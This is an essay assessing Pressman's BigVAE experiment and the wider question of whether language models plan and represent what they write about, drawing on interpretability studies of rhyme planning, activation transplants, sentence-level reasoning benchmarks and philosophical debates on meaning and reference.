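Pressman could have compared the vectors with plain prompting by pasting the waterworks passage into the opening and letting Mistral 7B continue. An experiment by Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, suggests what might have happened. They asked the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B for a four-line love poem and put a pancake recipe before the request as background. The poems they print are about love among maple syrup and batter. When the background was a paragraph about the strength of buried pipes, the model wrote about lovers in a "cast-iron bond". So an ordinary language model can put the content of one text into the form of another without an autoencoder, and its output reuses vocabulary from the first text, as BigVAE's does. BigVAE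 uses the base version of Mistral, so the comparison isn't exact, but it means that a blend of two contexts is not in itself evidence for the vector method.

Random vectors would be another useful control. They probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the vector had an effect in the waterworks example, because a random vector is very unlikely to put "ooze" and "rumors" into a dialogue about prediction. The control matters more for the Mars passage, where the opening alone could account for most of the result.

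Bystroński and colleagues used random vectors in their main experiments. To get more varied answers to one prompt, they passed the vectors into a language model through a small pretrained network called a projector, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Out of 30 answers, ordinary sampling gave 6.8 that differed in substance, and random vectors gave 16.5. They also tried combining the vectors of earlier answers, extrapolating far beyond the line between two of them. When another method supplied the first few answers, these combinations gave 16.2 distinct answers and random vectors gave 17.8. The direction of a vector therefore made little difference to variety, as long as the vector was far enough from the starting answers.

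They also increased the size of the random part to about 2,000 times its natural scale, which overwhelmed any meaning in the original vector, but neither the variety nor the quality of the answers changed much. This was partly because the model then rewrote each answer to fit the prompt. At the natural scale, removing the rewriting step lowered the quality score from 4.77 to 4.00. The experiment shows that a model can write sensible text while receiving a vector with no relevant content, so a fluent continuation is weak evidence of steering. It does not show that Pressman's vectors fail, because it measures variety and does not test whether a vector leads to a chosen subject.

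Nobody has published blind ratings of BigVAE's output either. Pressman and his readers knew which passage he had encoded when they judged whether the result fitted. A rater who saw only the output and several candidate passages would judge more fairly. Software could also do some of the measuring. LangSpace, from Carvalho and colleagues, has tools to move between vectors and to measure how well a model keeps different properties of a text separate.

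Bystroński and colleagues also argue that VAEs are the wrong tool for steering a language model. A VAE draws its vectors from a single connected region, but they say a language model's internal states form separate clusters by meaning. A continuous function can't map one connected region onto several separate clusters without also covering some of the gaps between them. Some vectors will therefore put the language model into states in these gaps, which will be unfamiliar to it without further training.

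This objection mostly doesn't apply to BigVAE, because Pressman did train the decoder further, with LoRA. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in the same paper. Random vectors drawn around a single centre also come from one connected cloud, and the projector would have to map them across the same gaps, yet the answers remained usable. The proof shows that gaps must exist, but not how many vectors land in them or how much worse the text gets when they do.

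### Measured results from writing sentence by sentence

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) gives proper scores for a generation loop much like BigVAE's. It adapts GPT-2 to solve problems by predicting a vector for each next sentence of its reasoning, and it compares two kinds of vector. Reconstruction vectors come from an autoencoder, as BigVAE's do. Predictive vectors come from an encoder trained on the question and the earlier steps to help produce the next step. In the version closest to BigVAE, the program decodes each vector into words and encodes those words again before predicting the next one. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

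| Method | Logic (ProsQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Planning (Blocksworld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no written steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Steps written token by token | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Reconstruction vectors | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Predictive vectors | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |

The planning column is the most relevant to BigVAE. The autoencoder reproduced every planning sentence in the test set word for word, yet a model using its vectors solved fewer problems than one that wrote no steps. A vector can therefore encode a sentence exactly and still be a poor basis for working out what should come next. Models using predictive vectors did much better, though still worse than ordinary token-by-token reasoning.

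Hwang and colleagues also warn that when several continuations are valid, training a model to match their vectors by squared error tends to make it predict a blurred average of them. The warning is about training, but it raises a doubt about whether the model card's technique of averaging several continuations improves quality.

Their results support Pressman's choice to have BigVAE decode each vector into words and encode it again at every span. Adding random noise to the vectors did less harm when their system also did this than when it passed vectors straight from step to step. Putting a vector into words appears to remove small errors before they build up. When GPT-4o rated the reasoning of a model that passed its vectors straight on, the steps scored below ordinary written reasoning, with the largest gap in logical soundness.

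The largest model Hwang and colleagues tested had 775 million parameters, about a ninth of Mistral 7B's size. They found that larger models were more sensitive to the training settings. They suspect that the gap with ordinary reasoning may widen with scale, because a heavily pretrained model has learned more token-level patterns that conflict with working in whole sentences.

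## Does the experiment show that language models represent what they write about?

Pressman's conclusion is about ordinary language models, but his evidence comes from BigVAE, which he made by training one of them further. His argument has three premises:

1. The router can decode a single vector into fitting text in different contexts.
2. A vector can guide the topic of a longer text.
3. Getting such vectors out of Mistral 7B took only a small amount of fine-tuning.

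He concludes that BigVAE taps into "something the underlying model already knows how to do".

The published samples give some support to the first two premises, but the samples often carry over words rather than ideas, and there are no baselines to compare them with. Even if both premises are true, they are only about BigVAE. The argument needs the third premise to reach a conclusion about Mistral, because almost any network could acquire the ability from scratch with enough training.

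### What a billion tokens of training could create

BigVAE was trained on only 1 billion tokens, whereas Meta pretrained LLaMa 2 on 2 trillion. A network of Mistral's size trained from random weights on a billion tokens would still write badly, so BigVAE's grammar and general knowledge must come almost entirely from Mistral.

The fine-tuning had to add the ability to read a vector, because Mistral 7B has no input for a list of 768 numbers that stands for a passage. A billion tokens is plenty for that. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes Vec2Text, a 2023 system that reconstructs text from the vectors of an OpenAI embedding model that came with no decoder. Vec2Text trained on about 350 million tokens and recovered 60% of 32-token passages exactly. This result shows that about a third of BigVAE's data can teach a pretrained model to read an unfamiliar kind of vector. It doesn't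 show that a decoder can learn to do so without pretraining, because Vec2Text also started from a pretrained language model.

Both versions of BigVAE started from Mistral 7B, but averaging vectors worked only after Pressman raised the KL weight. The layout that makes averaging possible therefore came at least partly from the training objective, which is further evidence that the training created part of what Pressman found. This matters because Pressman's theory places meaning in that kind of layout. Mistral may have a similar layout of its own, but we can't tell from BigVAE whether it does.

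The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, that Mistral's processing of a passage must already distinguish much of its content. Otherwise, a small add-on could not have learned to compress and rewrite passages so quickly. It doesn't follow that Mistral ever represents a whole passage as one object, or that it uses such a representation when it writes.

### A test on the unmodified model

A direct test would leave Mistral's weights unchanged. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, used a method that could be adapted for this. A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. They saved the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at the blank line between two paragraphs it had written. They then inserted those activations into a copy of the model whose prompt contained only a blank line, and had it generate text. Any resemblance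 between that text and the original second paragraph had to come from the inserted activations.

The researchers used an embedding model to score how closely each text resembled the real paragraph, with 1 being a perfect match. Text from a blank prompt scored 0.20, and text from transplanted activations scored 0.43. Text the model wrote when given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and text it wrote when given everything before the paragraph scored 0.82. So the activations at one position contained some information about the next paragraph, though they raised the score slightly less than the paragraph's first five tokens did.

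Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a trained decoder. They fitted a linear map from the activations to SONAR vectors, which SONAR then turned into text. An AI judge rated 76% of these texts as at least in a related field to the real paragraph, compared with 43% of the transplants. But 15% of the transplants shared details with some supporting facts, compared with only 3% of the SONAR texts. A trained decoder can score well on subject by learning which subjects tend to go with which activations. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a complex enough decoder might infer plans that the model does not have. BigVAE has the same weakness, since its encoder and router were both trained.

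One could test Pressman's first premise on Mistral itself by running the base model over the waterworks passage, saving the activations at the last token, and inserting them at the end of the Hermes dialogue and the dollar-store story. Raters who had not seen the source would then try to pick it from a list, with transplants from unrelated passages as the baseline. If they succeeded, that would show that the base model's own states can carry a subject into a new context. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a model can leave information spread over many tokens and retrieve it when needed. The ParaScopes results leave the question open for base models, since the Llama model had been tuned to follow instructions.

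### Is aboutness a matter of degree?

Pressman thinks base models represent what they are writing about, so he has to explain why they wander off topic and make things up. He says a base model writes towards a "superposition" of plausible texts, which narrows as words are sampled. He compares this narrowing to a falling temperature and concludes that aboutness is a continuous property of a text.

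Information theory supports part of this. Let *c* be the text so far, *w* the next token and *T* the topic of the finished text, all with the probabilities that the model itself implies. Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty, and:

$$H(T \mid c) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(T \mid c, w)\right] = I(T; w \mid c) \geq 0$$

The left side is the average drop in uncertainty about the topic after one more token. For example, a text that begins "The bank" might be about money or a river. If the next word is "flooded", the topic is nearly certain, but "was" hardly helps. A particular word can increase the uncertainty, as "however" often does, but the average drop is never negative because it equals the mutual information between token and topic.

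But being unsure which topic will come is different from having no topic. A forecaster who gives equal odds to rain and snow is talking about the weather just as much as one who is certain of rain. A model stuck repeating one word has almost no uncertainty left, yet its text is hardly about anything. The difference of degree here is in how specific the prediction is.

Measurements of this uncertainty also show that a narrow prediction is a poor guide to how well a model is handling its subject. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token prediction just before instruction-tuned models began to answer. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the entropy in Mistral 7B and raised it in Llama 3.1 8B, yet both became much better at school arithmetic.

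The superposition claim can also mean two things. On the "spread" reading, the model assigns non-negligible probability to many continuations. This is true of nearly any language model, so it reveals little about what happens inside one. On the "no-plan" reading, nothing inside the model settles where the text is going until the words are written. Pressman writes that before sampling, the model cannot "know exactly which of the possible texts it is writing". That is correct even for a model with a plan, since the sampler's random choices can make the text depart from it. But a model could still settle on something in advance, such as the word that will end a line.

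### Evidence that models plan ahead

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word written much earlier. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features (patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too. In a sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

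The no-plan reading is wrong for these poems. The spread reading fits them well, since the model had two candidate endings active at once. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

A later Anthropic experiment is closer to what Pressman was trying to do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder that runs in the opposite direction from BigVAE. One language model describes an activation in English, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 at the same line break, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese",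 reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Opus's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

This experiment also required training. An untrained copy of the model, asked to describe an activation, wrote nonsense. So BigVAE's need for fine-tuning is not in itself an argument against Pressman. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left Opus's weights unchanged and tested whether editing its state altered what Opus itself wrote, while Pressman edited the vectors of the fine-tuned BigVAE and observed what BigVAE wrote.

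Smaller models plan much less. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The model seems to have improvised its rhyme, which fits the no-plan reading. It did sometimes plan on programming problems. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the later "1" was already active before a comma, and suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma.

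Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma, which is especially relevant to Pressman's claim. The base model solved the programming problems where the instruction-tuned model improvised, but did worse on those where the tuned model planned. They conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly. The model must have an internal state that causes it both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Reading the later word from the activations is not enough, because a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but no plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model usually wrote "an" when the next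 word was going to be one like "accountant", and it did this less reliably when they switched off its features for the planned word.

Couplets were harder for these models. By changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen got the larger models to produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme did not make the new ending easier to reach. The models used information about the ending but did not build the line around it. This counts against an extreme no-plan reading, in which the models have no information about the ending, but it is far from the planning in Claude.

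Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked on the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Then the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, though on only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

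This result is a reason to be cautious about BigVAE, because extracting information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. It also shows that aboutness doesn't require planning, since Llama can make its second line rhyme with the first by looking back at a word instead of storing a plan.

Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. ParaScopes found information about whole paragraphs, but mostly about their subject, which can be available when the exact words aren't. Using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics, Pochinkov and colleagues found that text generated from transplanted activations had a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 when the activations came from before the blank line between paragraphs, 0.48 when they came from the blank line itself, and 0.65 when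 they came from after it. The model seems to settle on the next subject only when it reaches the blank line. ParaScopes is weaker evidence of planning than the couplet experiments, because the prompts in its main experiment described what to cover and some of the transplanted information may have come from them.

Other work finds planning more widely. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in rhyming and question answering across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that models retain information about correct continuations they didn't use. The second finding is the best support for a stronger version of Pressman's superposition, in which alternative continuations exist inside the model as well as in its output probabilities.

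Hanna and Ameisen found that planning only begins to appear in models of about Mistral 7B's size, so Mistral 7B probably plans little. Pressman was therefore roughly right that a base model like this doesn't plan most of its text in advance, but he was wrong if he meant that language models in general can't.

### From internal states to things in the world

Even if a model passed all these tests, the philosophical question could remain open. If Mistral has a state that carries the subject of a passage and controls what it writes, it has a usable internal representation. For that state to refer, it must also stand for something in the world, so that it can be right or wrong about it. BigVAE is trained to recover a passage, whether or not the passage is true. If someone encodes "The kettle is on" and the decoder writes "The kettle is off", the experiment can show that BigVAE got the sentence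 wrong, but not that it is wrong about the kettle.

The best-known argument of the kind Pressman complains about concerns this gap. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning because it sees only one side of this relation. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can make small talk. But when the other person is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

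The story's prediction about behaviour now looks wrong, since current language models easily answer practical questions like this one. They were also trained on far more than two people's chat, including many descriptions of bears and sticks. Their answers don't necessarily refute the argument about reference, because its defenders can say that a model gives good advice because people who knew about bears wrote the text it learned from.

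Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, that reference is the wrong test. Many meaningful words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing. They think much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts and what follows from it. A model can learn such relations from text, and its internal states may reflect them. Pressman's "latent logic" and his use of Keller's colour words are both close to this idea.

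The reply is a strong defence of meaning, but it only partly answers the question of aboutness, because relations between concepts may not determine what the concepts stand for. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a description of a symmetrical world, all the relations would stay the same, yet the description would be about different things. Mollo and Millière (2023) try to close this gap in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, arguing that an internal state can refer to a thing if it carries information about that thing and has been selected for doing so. Text carries information about the world because people write in response to it. They think the case for reference is especially good for models tuned on human feedback, since people judge the answers partly by whether they are true. The base version of Mistral 7B had no such tuning, so it is harder to show that its internal states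 refer to things.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models have only derived intentionality, which means that what they write is about something only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that displays 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people designed it and read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, arguing that their training objective captures statistical regularities in language and contains no conditions for truth.

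That last step isn't justified, because a model can learn much that its objective doesn't mention. The training objective doesn't mention planned rhymes either, yet Claude acquired features for them because they helped with prediction. Keshet's requirement that a state mean something *to the system* is harder to meet, and better steering would not help. Someone can control a thermometer's reading by bending the metal strip inside it, but that doesn't make the reading meaningful to the thermometer.

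Pressman's experiment could provide evidence for the kind of conceptual role Piantadosi and Hill describe if a vector reliably introduced consequences that the source passage never mentioned, without reusing its words. The sample in which rain drenches the dog's fur is suggestive, but an ordinary language model would do the same once it had written "rain". The experiment has no bearing on whether the states refer to real rain, because it compares text only with other text.

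Whether a model has subjective experience is a further question from whether it represents what it writes about. Pressman says that Mu's passage sounds like the work of something with subjective experience, then describes an experiment on aboutness, so readers could easily take the experiment as evidence of experience. Many philosophers and psychologists accept that people have mental states that are about things without being conscious, such as beliefs they aren't currently thinking of. If they are right, showing that Mistral represents rain would not show that Mistral or Mu has subjective experience. Keshet's account makes aboutness and experience harder to separate, since one of its reasons for denying the thermometer intrinsic intentionality is that the thermometer doesn't experience temperature. But BigVAE doesn't measure experience, or anything that Pressman argues is connected to it.
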